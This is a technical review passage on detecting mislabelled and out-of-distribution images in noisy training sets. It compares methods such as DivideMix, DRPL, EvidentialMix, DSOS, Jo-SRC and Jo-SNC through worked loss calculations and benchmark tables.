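Having each network sort the training images for the other helps mainly when the label noise is very heavy. With 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels redrawn, the full method reached 31.5% test accuracy, compared with 27.7% for a single network that did its own sorting. But 1.6 of those 3.8 points came from averaging the two networks' predictions at test time. On CIFAR-10 with up to 80% of the labels redrawn, sorting for each other added less than half a point when the averaging was removed.

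### Foreign images end up with the mislabelled ones

DivideMix sorts the images into only two sets, so a foreign image with a high loss gets a pseudo-label just as a mislabelled one does. The loss could separate the two kinds if the network were confident about mislabelled images and unsure about foreign ones. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network sees a deer labelled "frog" and predicts 90% deer, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes. The loss is 4.5. For an accordion labelled "frog", the network might give every class 10%, and the loss would be 2.3. Foreign images would then form a middle group between the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones.

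Many foreign images differ from the accordion, however. If the network is 90% confident that a bus is a truck, the bus also has a loss of 4.5 when it is labelled "frog". If the label is "truck", the loss is 0.1, so the bus looks clean. A correctly labelled deer in poor light might have a loss of 2.3.

Sachdeva and colleagues plotted the losses after 100 epochs of DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise. The losses of the clean images were separate from the rest, but those of the mislabelled and out-of-distribution images were nearly indistinguishable. A mixture model with a third component wouldn't separate these two groups, because their losses overlap.

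Their results also suggest that this confusion lowers accuracy. When CIFAR-100 images replaced 30% of the training set, DivideMix reached 89.3% accuracy, while EvidentialMix, which leaves out suspected foreign images, reached 92.9%. With 30% ID noise instead, the gap was only one point (94.3% and 95.3%). The two methods differ in other ways too, but the larger gap with foreign images is what we would expect if pseudo-labelling them does harm.

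### Class-dependent errors overlap with clean data

Suppose 40% of the deer in CIFAR-10 are mislabelled and the network has learned only what deer have in common, so its predicted probabilities match the proportions of the labels. The loss on a correctly labelled deer is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong label has a probability of 4.4% and a loss of 3.1. If every mislabelled deer is called "horse", that label has a probability of 40% and a loss of 0.92. The gap in loss between clean and mislabelled deer shrinks from 2.6 to 0.4, and in practice images of the same kind can easily differ in loss by more than 0.4.

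*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* compares the losses of clean and noisy images for its four noise types, using 100 classes of ImageNet32 after 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Noisy images tended to have higher losses in all four cases. The losses of clean and noisy images overlapped much more with class-dependent noise than with uniform noise, even though the class-dependent sets contained less noise (50% compared with 80%). The overlap has a different cause for OOD noise, where a coyote labelled "wolf" has a low loss because it looks like a wolf.

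The paper also gives ROC curves, which plot a method's rate of correct detections against its rate of false ones as its threshold changes. The small-loss rule did fairly well on uniform noise and poorly on class-dependent noise, whether the noise was ID or OOD. Training with mixup didn't fix this.

The effect on accuracy is clearest from a comparison between plain mixup and the method of Arazo and colleagues, which combines mixup with the small-loss rule. These are the paper's best/last accuracies in percent:

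| Noise on ImageNet32 | Mixup alone | Mixup with the small-loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% uniform ID | 53.8 / 31.3 | 63.6 / 62.7 |
| 50% class-dependent ID | 52.0 / 37.6 | 52.2 / 51.6 |
| 60% uniform OOD | 58.5 / 44.8 | 59.3 / 58.9 |
| 80% uniform OOD | 47.4 / 26.9 | 39.3 / 38.4 |
| 50% class-dependent OOD | 60.6 / 56.4 | 60.6 / 60.2 |

The rule adds almost 10 points to best accuracy for uniform ID noise, but almost nothing for class-dependent noise of either kind. It lowers best accuracy by 8 points when 80% of the images are foreign, possibly because it replaces so many labels with predictions that cannot be right. It still keeps the network from getting much worse late in training, as the last accuracies show.

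Class-dependent noise can also spoil the warm-up. On CIFAR-10 with "40%" class-dependent noise, Li and colleagues found that ten epochs of ordinary training made the network so confident that most losses were close to zero, which left the mixture little to separate. Their remedy is to subtract the entropy of the prediction from the warm-up loss:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so this term discourages confident predictions and spreads the losses out. DivideMix then reached 93.4%, compared with 85.0% for plain training.

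Many wrong labels probably still end up in the labelled set. When Li and colleagues stopped blending that set's labels with predictions, accuracy under class-dependent noise fell by 5.7 points, to 87.7%. The same change lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points when 20% or 50% of the labels were redrawn uniformly.

### Hard images look noisy

If a snowstorm half hides the wolf in a correctly labelled image, the network might give "wolf" a probability of 20%. The loss is then 1.61, and the mixture model in the earlier example gives the image a 60% probability of being noise. A classifier can often learn the most from such hard images, because it already recognises the easy ones.

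A two-part mixture makes this worse when there is little noise to find, because it always fits two groups. On a clean dataset, the "noisy" group consists of hard images. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* reports results on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, where plain training reached 74.6% and mixup 78.3%. Arazo and colleagues' method reached 70.6% but ended at 64.8%, and the paper's own method, DRPL, reached 72.3%. The paper's explanation is that a high loss marks difficult samples as well as wrong labels, so these methods discard useful information. Trying to clean a fairly clean dataset this way could therefore reduce accuracy.

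### Relabelling every image first

To widen the gap between clean and noisy losses, DRPL (distribution robust pseudo-labelling) stops training on the given labels, then checks which images still match those labels.

In the first stage, the network trains on the given labels for 40 epochs at a high learning rate. For the next 60 epochs, the method replaces the label of every image, clean or not, with the network's prediction, and updates these pseudo-labels each epoch. It then measures the loss against the original labels, which it did not use for training during those 60 epochs.

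The deer example shows why this can work. After the first 40 epochs, the network might predict 60% deer and 40% horse for a typical deer. When it then trains on its own predictions, an extra loss term penalises uncertain ones, so the prediction tends to move towards 100% deer. The loss then falls towards zero for deer labelled "deer" and rises steeply for deer labelled "horse". Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, but this does little harm to detection as long as the new mistakes don't repeat the original ones. If the network has learned to classify snowy wolves as foxes, its pseudo-labels will repeat the error and those images will look correctly labelled.

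DRPL fits a two-part beta mixture to these losses and keeps the labels only of images with at most a 5% probability of noise. A second network trains on those labels and on pseudo-labels for the other images. The method then measures the loss against the original labels again and raises the limit to 50%. A third network trains on the final split. The three stages take 575 epochs in total on ImageNet32, compared with 300 for each of DivideMix's two networks on CIFAR.

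The table gives DRPL's detection rates on ImageNet32. Clean images are the positives, which fits the pattern of the results. The true positive rate is therefore the share of clean images that DRPL keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of noisy images that it wrongly keeps.

| Type of error | Noise | True positives, ID noise | False positives, ID noise | True positives, OOD noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
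| Uniform | 20% | 89% | 2% | 89% |
| Uniform | 40% | 94% | 5% | 90% |
| Uniform | 60% | 92% | 5% | 87% |
| Uniform | 80% | 83% | 5% | 79% |
| Class-dependent | 10% | 82% | 2% | 83% |
| Class-dependent | 30% | 90% | 4% | 86% |
| Class-dependent | 50% | 87% | 11% | 85% |

With 50% class-dependent ID noise, the method keeps 87% of the clean images and 11% of the noisy ones, so about 11% of the kept labels are wrong. With 80% uniform noise, it keeps a smaller share of the noisy images, but 19% of the kept labels are wrong because there are four noisy images for every clean one. A rival method that keeps the images on which the network is most confident does much worse on class-dependent ID noise. At 50% noise, it keeps 64% of the clean images and 34% of the noisy ones, so about 35% of its kept labels are wrong.

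DRPL's better detection coincides with higher accuracy. At 50% class-dependent ID noise, it reached 68.2% accuracy, 16 percentage points above the method of Arazo and colleagues. Part of that gain may come from how DRPL trains after the split.

A high level of class-dependent OOD noise remains a problem for DRPL. The paper attributes this to how easily networks confuse the inserted images with the listed classes. Since DRPL still keeps 85% of the clean images at that level, the problem must come mainly from the foreign lookalikes it also keeps. DRPL also does not separate foreign images from mislabelled ones, and it gives pseudo-labels to both.

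DRPL's advantage is small on real web images. With all the WebVision images for the first 50 classes, DRPL reached 82.1%, mixup 80.8% and DivideMix 78.2%. With only the Google images and a different network, DRPL reached 77.1%, about the same as the 77.3% that Li and colleagues reported for DivideMix. DRPL flagged 17% of the images in the larger set as noisy. The 2021 hand count found about 30% noise among the Google images for these classes, so DRPL probably missed many errors, although the set's Flickr images may be cleaner.

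### Using the whole training history

A single loss value also doesn't show how the loss changed during training. Jia, Li and colleagues, in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, recorded the probability that a network gave to each image's label in every epoch. For mislabelled images, this probability was lower on average and varied more, especially in the second half of training.

They inserted label errors into CIFAR-100, recorded these histories, and trained a small second network to recognise the histories of mislabelled images. This detector also works on other datasets without retraining. They then used such detectors to remove suspect images from CIFAR-10 and trained again. With 20% uniform noise, accuracy was 91.1%, about the same as after removing exactly the mislabelled images (91.0%). With 80% noise it was 55.5%, far below the 87.4% from perfect removal. A much simpler measure, AUM,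 subtracts the highest other class's score from the labelled class's score and averages the difference over all epochs. It stayed within 1.6 points of the detector on both CIFAR datasets and did better in two of the four CIFAR-100 tests.

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) made a broader comparison by splitting detectors into three parts: how to measure the disagreement between a prediction and a label, how to combine the measurements from different epochs, and whether the network trains on the images it scores. They tested the combinations in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data. The synthetic errors on images were either uniform or "pairflip", which gives all the mislabelled images from a class the same wrong label.

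Each detector uses a threshold that flags as many samples as the dataset has wrong labels. Its score is the share of wrong labels it misses, which is also the share of its flags that are false alarms, because the two totals are equal. When 20% of the labels are wrong, flagging at random would miss 80% of them.

The most reliable detector averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the logit margin, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the labelled class. The table compares it with the small-loss rule applied at the last epoch, which for each dataset is the one with the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels:

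| Dataset and noise | Missed by last-epoch loss | Missed by averaged margin | Fewest missed by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 9.0% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 12.6% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% human errors | 33.9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors | 15.8% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
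| Clothing1M, 38% real errors | 32.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% real errors | 43.8% | 35.1% | 33.1% |

The margin helps most with pairflip errors because it compares the label with the highest-scoring other class. Suppose a network predicts 60% deer and 40% horse for a deer mislabelled "horse", and 35% deer with no other class above 20% for a hard but correctly labelled deer. The mislabelled image has a loss of 0.92 and the clean one 1.05, so the small-loss rule ranks the clean image as more suspect. Their margins are 0.41 and at most −0.56, so the margin correctly ranks the mislabelled image as more suspect.

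Confident Learning usually scores each image with a network that hasn't trained on it, so that memorisation doesn't affect the scores. In most settings this helped some versions of Confident Learning but made margin-based detectors worse. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip errors, the margin at the last epoch missed 11.7% of the errors when the network had trained on the images and 29.1% when it hadn't. Pickler and colleagues suggest that training on only part of the data makes the networks weaker.

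This method of choosing thresholds is fair for comparing scores, but it can't be used in practice because the number of wrong labels is unknown. If 20% of the labels are wrong and 30% of the images are flagged, a third of the flags will be false alarms even with a perfect detector. DivideMix and DRPL instead use mixture models to estimate a cut-off from the losses, but the benchmark doesn't test that step. It tests only DivideMix's loss ranking, and it leaves out methods that need special training, which would include DRPL.

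The benchmark doesn't test OOD noise as a separate kind either. All its synthetic errors swap one listed class for another, and its measure assumes that a specialist can give every flagged image a correct label from the list. Food-101N and Clothing1M may contain OOD images, but the results don't separate them from mislabelled ones.

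## How do agreement and confidence separate the three kinds?

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the label, not on how the network divides the rest among the other classes. Methods designed for mixed contamination also use that division, measuring both whether the prediction agrees with the label and how confident the prediction is.

After warm-up, the network should confidently predict "wolf" for a correctly labelled wolf, which matches the label. For a dog labelled "wolf", it should confidently predict "dog", which doesn't match. For a zoo map labelled "wolf", its prediction should be unconfident, because it has learned no shared pattern that fits the map.

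Agreement and confidence can separate the three kinds only during part of training. At the start, the network's confidence is low on every image, and by the end it may be high on all of them because the network has memorised the labels. On CIFAR-100, the 2021 method of Albert and colleagues starts sorting at epoch 51 of 100, just after the first cut in the learning rate. EvidentialMix starts sorting after its sorting network has warmed up for 30 epochs.

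### The evidential loss

In EvidentialMix, Sachdeva and colleagues train one network to sort the images and another to classify them. The sorting network has no softmax. It treats each class score as an amount of evidence e_c for that class, with negative scores set to zero, and computes

α_c = e_c + 1 and S = α_1 + … + α_C

The predicted probability of class c is α_c / S. With no evidence for anything, every class has α_c = 1 and the prediction is uniform. The loss for an image is

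ℓ = Σ_c [ (y_c − α_c/S)² + α_c(S − α_c) / (S²(S + 1)) ]

The first term is the squared gap between the label and the prediction. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the prediction, which shrinks as the total evidence grows.

Suppose there are ten classes and an image is labelled "frog". If the network outputs 90 units of evidence for "frog" and none for any other class, then S = 100 and the prediction is 91% frog. The squared gaps add up to 0.009 and the uncertainty to 0.002, so the loss is about 0.01. If it outputs no evidence for any class, as it might for an accordion, the two parts are 0.90 and 0.08, and the loss is 0.98. If it assigns the 90 units to "deer" instead, the loss is 1.81. The loss therefore rises from clean to foreign to mislabelled images.

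Cross-entropy also gives the accordion a loss in the middle, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. The loss for a deer labelled "frog" rises from 4.5 to 6.8 as the network's probability for "deer" rises from 90% to 99%, so the losses of mislabelled images spread over a wide range. The evidential loss can never exceed 2. It rises only from 1.81 to 1.98 as the evidence for "deer" grows from 90 to 990 units, so the losses of mislabelled images stay close together.

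Sachdeva and colleagues split the losses into three groups by fitting a mixture of 20 Gaussian curves, where DivideMix uses two. Curves with a mean of at most 0.3 count as clean, those with a mean of at least 0.7 as ID noise, and those in between as OOD noise. Each image goes to the group with the highest total probability. These cut-offs make sense only if the losses are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would put the accordion at about 0.54.

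Using many curves lets each group have any shape, and a group can be almost empty if the data contains little of that kind. A two-part mixture, by contrast, always produces two groups. But Sachdeva and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand, choosing values that gave stable results on CIFAR-10.

The middle band, meant for foreign images, also includes images that are merely difficult. Suppose the network finds only 10 units of evidence for an image's true class. If the label is right, the rescaled loss is 0.14 and the image still counts as clean. If the label is wrong, the loss is 0.69, just inside the middle band. With only 3 units of evidence, even a correctly labelled image falls in that band, at 0.32.

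The two networks improve each other over the 200 epochs after warm-up. The classifying network leaves out the images that the sorting network flags as foreign, then supplies new labels for training the sorting network. In plots from epoch 100, with 60% noise on CIFAR-10, the three groups form separate peaks, and the groups also separate when all the noise is of one kind. But the plots don't show detection rates, and the foreign images in these tests had random labels, so few of them looked like the class they were labelled as.

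### Averaging the prediction with the label

The 2021 method by Albert and colleagues, DSOS, aims to find foreign images more reliably, because they are the most common kind of noise in search results. It averages the label y with the softmax prediction p, then measures how spread out the average is:

s = −log Σ_c ((y_c + p_c) / 2)²

This measure of spread is called the collision entropy. Multiplying out the square gives

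s = log 4 − log(1 + 2p_y + Σ_c p_c²)

which shows what the score combines. The term p_y is the probability of the label, so it measures agreement. The sum Σp_c² measures confidence. It is 1 when all the probability is on one class and 1/C when the prediction is uniform.

With 100 classes, a fully confident match scores 0, because the average is 100% on one class. A fully confident mismatch scores log 2, or 0.69, because the average is 50% on each of two classes. A uniform prediction scores 1.36. Scores now rise from clean to mislabelled to foreign images.

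Albert and colleagues call 0.69 the pivot. Images below it count as clean, and a two-part beta mixture divides the images above it into ID and OOD noise. These are the scores for several predictions, with any remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes:

| Prediction for an image labelled "fox" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% fox | 0.00 | Clean |
| 50% fox | 0.57 | Clean |
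| 20% fox | 1.02 | Noisy, probably foreign |
| 90% wolf | 0.79 | Noisy, probably mislabelled |
| 75% wolf and 25% fox | 0.63 | Clean |
| 1% for every class | 1.36 | Noisy, foreign |

The second row shows why the method uses collision entropy. Ordinary (Shannon) entropy also gives 0.69 for a confident mismatch, but it gives 1.71 for the half-confident match. An image that the network classifies correctly with 50% confidence would then look noisier than a clear labelling error. Collision entropy gives less weight to the many small probabilities, so that image stays among the clean ones.

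The wolf in the fifth row is mislabelled but counts as clean. Whenever the network splits its prediction between the label and one other class, with probability q on the label, the score is log 2 − log(1 + q²), which is always below the pivot. Class-dependent errors produce such predictions. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, where a quarter of the wolf pictures carried the label "fox", the shared pattern leads the network to predict exactly 75% wolf and 25% fox, so every mislabelled wolf would count as clean. Albert and colleagues tested the score only on labels changed uniformly at random, where this problem hardly matters.

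Some correctly labelled images also end up just above the pivot. Albert and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the method replaces the labels of images it judges mislabelled with the network's predictions, which for correctly labelled images usually match the original labels.

The method also makes predictions more confident by penalising their entropy during warm-up, so that clean and mislabelled images move away from the foreign ones. When the noise is class-dependent, DivideMix's warm-up penalises confident predictions instead.

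### How well do the scores separate the groups?

Albert and colleagues compared the scores after warm-up on CIFAR-100, with r_in = r_out = 0.2 and foreign images from ImageNet32. These are the AUROCs in percent for each kind of image against the other two:

| Score | Clean | ID noise | OOD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 95 | 87 | 81 |
| Evidential loss, three-part mixture | 93 | 90 | 75 |
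| Shannon entropy of the averaged label | 91 | 81 | 94 |
| Collision entropy of the averaged label | 93 | 85 | 92 |

The evidential loss is best at finding mislabelled images, while collision entropy is much better than the evidential loss at finding out-of-distribution ones. Each score does best on the kind of noise at the end of its scale and less well on the kind in the middle, which can be confused with the kinds on either side. Compared with collision entropy, Shannon entropy scores two points higher on out-of-distribution images and four points lower on mislabelled ones.

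Some of these numbers overstate how well a score separates the two kinds of noise. When the foreign images are compared with all the others, three quarters of the others are clean and one quarter are mislabelled. A score that separated clean images from noise perfectly, but ranked the two kinds of noise at random, would therefore have an AUROC of 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5% for each kind. The cross-entropy loss is at or below that level for both kinds, which fits the earlier finding that it barely separates them. In the two noise columns, only the evidential loss on ID noise and the two entropies on OOD noise exceed 87.5%.

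The 75% for the evidential loss is even lower than the figure for ordinary cross-entropy, though the evidential loss is meant to pick out foreign images. Albert and colleagues attribute this to the loss not distinguishing foreign images from other images with unconfident predictions. The number of classes may matter as well. Each class starts with one unit in α_c, so with 100 classes a network needs 900 units of evidence to reach the certainty that 90 units give with ten classes. If it still produces only 90 units, the three losses in the earlier example become 0.28, 1.00 and 1.23, which puts the foreign images much closer to the mislabelled ones. The clear peaks in the CIFAR-10 plots may therefore not appear for datasets with many classes.

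Giving up five points on ID noise to gain 17 on OOD noise looks worthwhile for search results like those in mini-WebVision, where foreign images far outnumber mislabelled ones. The evidential loss might be the better choice for Clothing1M, where most errors are one type of garment labelled as another. But the comparison covers only one noise setting and comes from the paper that introduced the collision-entropy score.

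At 80% total noise, the method's mixture fit breaks down. Albert and colleagues found that the peak of the curve for mislabelled images could fall outside the range of possible scores, so they replaced the mixture's probability of ID noise with a fixed cut-off at 0.5. The cut-off probably applies to rescaled scores, because all raw scores below 0.69 count as clean. A user would have to notice the bad fit and change the rule by hand.

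With that change, DSOS still had the highest accuracy of the methods tested at this noise level. Its best accuracy was 50.0% with 60% foreign and 20% mislabelled images, only four points above plain training, and 43.7% with 40% of each, only two points above. The gain was far larger at the end of training, when DSOS had 49.1% accuracy with 60% foreign images, 23 points above plain training.

### Comparing two altered copies of an image

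*Jo-SRC* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measures confidence indirectly by checking whether the network gives the same class to two altered copies, or views, of each image, such as different crops.

Before this test, the method picks out clean images with a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With m = (p + y)/2, the score is

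P_clean = 1 − ½ Σ_c p_c log₂(p_c / m_c) − ½ Σ_c y_c log₂(y_c / m_c)

The score runs from 0 to 1. If all of the label's weight is on one class, the score depends only on the probability q that the network gives to that class. It is about 0.95 for q = 90%, 0.69 for q = 50% and 0.24 for q = 10%. The score therefore ranks images in the same order as the cross-entropy loss and adds no information for separating the kinds of noise. Jo-SRC smooths the labels by an amount that depends on a setting, which shifts these values.

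Yao and colleagues use this score because its fixed range lets them apply one threshold to every batch. Co-teaching and similar methods keep a fixed share of each batch, although some batches contain more noise than others. DivideMix avoids that problem by measuring the loss of the whole training set before every epoch, which takes extra time. In Jo-SRC, the threshold starts low, so that early training uses most of the images, and rises to 0.95 by the last epoch.

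Jo-SRC applies the two-view test to the images below the threshold. It judges an image to be foreign if the most likely class differs between the views, and mislabelled if the class is the same. A deer should still look like a deer after cropping, while an accordion might look slightly like a bridge in one view and like a keyboard in the other.

The test fails when an out-of-distribution image consistently resembles one class. A bus that the network classifies as a truck in both views counts as ID noise, however low the network's confidence. Even when two classes are equally likely and the predictions for the two views are independent, they agree half the time.

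Jo-SRC adds a term to the training loss that reinforces its own sorting of images. The term pulls the two predictions for an image together if the image was classed as clean or mislabelled, and pushes them apart if it was classed as foreign. This makes an accordion easier to recognise as foreign. But if a mislabelled deer fails the test once, the term pushes its predictions apart too, so it will probably fail again.

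Yao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR80N-O, which keeps 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treats the last 20 as foreign, so r_out = 0.2. They then changed some of the other labels. The table gives precision, the share of the images assigned to a group that belong there, at the best and the last epoch. Its final column gives the share of foreign images among all the noisy ones, calculated from the stated rates:

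| ID noise | Precision for ID noise | Precision for OOD noise | Foreign share of all noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_in = 0.16, uniform | 60.9% / 42.6% | 59.5% / 54.4% | 55.6% |
| r_in = 0.40, uniform | 83.9% / 65.9% | 40.7% / 38.8% | 33.3% |
| r_in = 0.64, uniform | 96.3% / 72.8% | 26.7% / 24.6% | 23.8% |
| r_in = 0.32, class-dependent | 45.9% / 45.5% | 64.0% / 45.4% | 38.5% |

The final column gives the precision of choosing at random among the images left after the first step, assuming that step removed exactly the clean images. With uniform noise, Jo-SRC's precision is only slightly higher. The first step actually leaves some clean images in, so random choice would be less precise than the column shows, and the two-view test improves on it by more than the table suggests. But with r_in = 0.64, about three quarters of the images that Jo-SRC classifies as foreign are not foreign.

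The foreign classes in this dataset are difficult because they include tigers and willow trees, while lions, leopards and oaks stay on the class list. A network may well classify a tiger as a leopard in both views.

Precision also falls between the best and the last epoch in every row. We would expect this if the network memorises some of the labels, since it makes the same prediction for both views of a memorised image.

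### Softer tests and a threshold for each class

In January 2026, *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* presented Jo-SNC, an extension of Jo-SRC that changes the sorting in three ways.

An image whose own score is too low can still count as clean. The method looks up its ten nearest neighbours in the network's features, and the image passes if all ten carry its label and their average score is above the threshold. A photo of a wolf half hidden by a snowstorm could pass this way if its features are close to those of other wolf photos.

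Jo-SNC judges an image to be foreign if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions for its two views is high enough, whereas Jo-SRC compares only the most likely class in each view. Suppose the network predicts 90% truck and 10% ship for one view of a bus, but 55% truck and 45% ship for the other. Jo-SRC would find the same top class in both views and call the bus mislabelled. The divergence is 0.12, so Jo-SNC would judge the bus to be foreign if its threshold were lower than that. According to the paper, using the divergence helps late in training, when the top classes tend to agree for every kind of image.

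The paper describes the new test as a relaxed version of the old one, but the two can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the network gives an image of an accordion a probability of nearly 1% for every class in both views. Tiny differences then decide the top class, which could easily differ between the views, so Jo-SRC would probably classify the image as foreign. Jo-SNC would classify it as mislabelled, because the divergence, which measures how stable a prediction is rather than how confident, is almost zero.

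The third change replaces the preset thresholds. For each class, Jo-SNC averages the scores of the images with that label and updates the threshold gradually from epoch to epoch:

τ_new = ω τ_old + (1 − ω) × average score

It does this separately for the clean score and for the divergence between views. A hard-to-learn class has lower clean scores and so gets a lower threshold, which stops the method from rejecting most of its images. One weakness is that some images are nearly always below the average, even in a class with no errors. The paper also sets ω to 0.995, 0.975 or 0.925 as the rate of uniform noise increases, and someone with an unchecked folder of images wouldn't know which to choose.

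The paper reports how accuracy on CIFAR80N-O changes when one part of the sorting is replaced:

| Version | r_in = 0.40, uniform | r_in = 0.32, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jo-SNC | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Clean images by their own score only | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Clean images by their neighbours only | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Foreign images by a change of top class | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| One average threshold for all classes | 60.9% | 60.1% |
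| Thresholds from a Gaussian mixture | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Preset thresholds, as in Jo-SRC | 59.9% | 57.7% |

Per-class thresholds help more than the new divergence test for out-of-distribution images. With class-dependent noise, replacing preset thresholds with per-class ones adds 5.3 points, while the divergence test adds 0.4. Class-dependent errors affect some classes much more than others, so a single threshold suits few of them.

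The paper also plots the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the target images found. Jo-SNC scores higher than Jo-SRC on both clean and foreign images in all the settings shown. For clean images, Jo-SNC's score keeps rising during training, while Jo-SRC's falls towards the end, most clearly at the highest noise level.

On real web images, Jo-SNC reached 80.1% accuracy on mini-WebVision when tested on ImageNet's validation images, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier method using the same network. On Food101-N it reached 88.0%, against 86.7% for Jo-SRC and 84.5% for plain training. Better sorting explains only part of these gains, because Jo-SNC also changes how it trains on each group.

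### Margin-based methods

Two methods from 2025 use margins, meaning the gap between two of the network's outputs, to decide what kind of noise an image is.

Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, keep the basic order of Jo-SRC. Their method, RSS-MGM, sorts the images in these steps:

1. Count an image as clean if its Jensen-Shannon score is above 0.75 or the network gives its label a probability above 0.9.
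2. Make a lightly altered and a heavily altered view of each remaining image, and judge the image to be foreign if the most likely class differs.
3. For the others, subtract the second-highest class score from the highest and average the result over the two views. If this margin is above 0.9, keep the image and replace its label.
4. Discard the rest along with the foreign images.

The second condition in step 1 is meant to find more clean images, but it can't add any if the formulas are applied as written. A Jensen-Shannon score of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of about 58% for the label, so every image above 90% has already passed the first condition.

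The margin in step 3 is more useful because it catches foreign images that happen to get the same top class twice. If the network gives an accordion almost equal scores for every class, the margin is near zero and the method discards the image. The threshold is not very strict, though. A lead of 0.9 in the scores before softmax makes the top class only about 2.5 times as likely as the next, so an image with 5% for its top class and 2% for the next would pass.

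With r_in = 0.16, RSS-MGM reached 67.3% classification accuracy on CIFAR80N-O. This fell to 64.8% without the two-view test and to 65.4% without the score margin. Zhao and colleagues say that the method separates the two kinds of noise more accurately than earlier ones, but their tables give only classification accuracy.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR80N-O, averaged over the last ten epochs:

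| Method | r_in = 0.16, uniform | r_in = 0.40, uniform | r_in = 0.64, uniform | r_in = 0.32, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 29.4% | 13.9% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| Jo-SRC (2021) | 65.8% | 58.5% | 29.8% | 53.0% |
| RSS-MGM (2025) | 67.3% | 61.6% | 39.9% | 59.8% |
| Jo-SNC (2026) | 67.8% | 61.8% | 41.1% | 62.6% |

The newer methods add only about two points at the lowest noise level but ten or more at the highest. RSS-MGM was trained for 300 epochs and the other two methods for 200, which may account for some of its lead over Jo-SRC. All the methods use a small seven-layer network. Plain training does far worse here than in the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-100, so the large gap between the first two rows shouldn't be taken as typical. On Food101-N, RSS-MGM scores higher than Jo-SNC (88.7% against 88.0%), the reverse of their order in the table.

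Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space*, change the network's output instead. They point out that softmax makes the classes compete, so an error in one class's probability affects all the others. Their network has a separate yes-or-no classifier for every class, so unlike a softmax network, it can classify an image as belonging to none of them.

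To find clean images, the method averages these answers over an image's nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. The neighbour margin is the averaged "yes" probability of the label minus the mean of the highest "yes" probabilities among the other classes. A high margin indicates a correct label. The cut-off varies by class, for the same reason as in Jo-SNC.

For foreign images they define a negative margin. If n_c is the probability that the image does not belong to class c, then

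M = |n_y − max n_c|, with the maximum over all classes other than the label y

and a small M is meant to indicate a foreign image. For an accordion labelled "frog", the network might be 98% sure that it isn't a frog and 99% sure that it isn't a ship, so M is 0.01. For a correctly labelled frog, n_y might be 5%, which makes M about 0.94.

However, a deer labelled "frog" can also have an M of 0.01, since the network is about as sure that the deer isn't a frog as that it isn't a ship. As printed, the formula separates images with a plausible label from the rest, but not foreign images from mislabelled ones. Taking the lowest n_c among the other classes would work better. The network might be only 5% sure that the deer isn't a deer, which would give M = 0.93, while for the accordion even the lowest n_c should be high. The method also classifies a fixed share of the images, r_out, as foreign,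 starting from the smallest M, so the user has to guess that share in advance.

Pan and colleagues report average improvements of 4.55% in accuracy and 6.17% in AUROC on a noisy version of CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes. The AUROC measures how well foreign images are recognised in the test set, not how well the method sorts the training set. The foreign test images come from the same classes as the foreign training images, so foreign images of new kinds would probably be harder to recognise.

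### When confidence is misleading

All of these methods need the network to be more confident about mislabelled images than about foreign ones. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* that training on noisy labels can remove this difference, at least on test images. They took classifiers already trained with seven methods for noisy labels and measured how well standard confidence scores separated foreign test images from misclassified images of known classes.

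For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified known-class images from foreign images fell from about 71% after training on clean labels to about 50% after training on noisy ones. The classifier made fewer errors on the known classes after noisy training, but its remaining errors had the same range of scores as the foreign images. Across all the classifiers, 93% of the misclassified images were in the less confident half of the known test images.

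Measuring confidence differently doesn't solve this. Mao and colleagues mainly used the energy score, −log Σ exp(z_c), which is high when all the class scores are low. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when they used the maximum softmax probability, the entropy or the margin between the top two classes, though they ran each experiment only once. They didn't directly test the sorting of a training set, but a mislabelled wolf that the network can't recognise would cause the same problem there. The network's prediction would be unconfident and wouldn't match the label, so every score in this section would tend to treat the image as foreign.

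Foreign images can also get confident predictions. Zhou, Li and Li argue in *Content Diversity-guided Ambiguity Mitigation for Open-Set Noisy Label Learning* that mislabelled and foreign images both lead to overconfident wrong predictions when they lie near the boundaries between classes. A coyote labelled "dog" may get a confident prediction of "wolf" and look mislabelled. If it is labelled "wolf" instead, the confident prediction matches the label, so the evidential loss, the collision entropy and the Jensen-Shannon score all classify it as clean.

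Such lookalikes are especially common in medicine. *Unleashing the potential of open-set noisy samples against label noise* notes that classes in medical images look very similar, which makes foreign images particularly hard to identify. A rash from a disease outside the class list may differ only in small details from a rash caused by a listed disease, and a network that has learned the listed disease could be confident about both.

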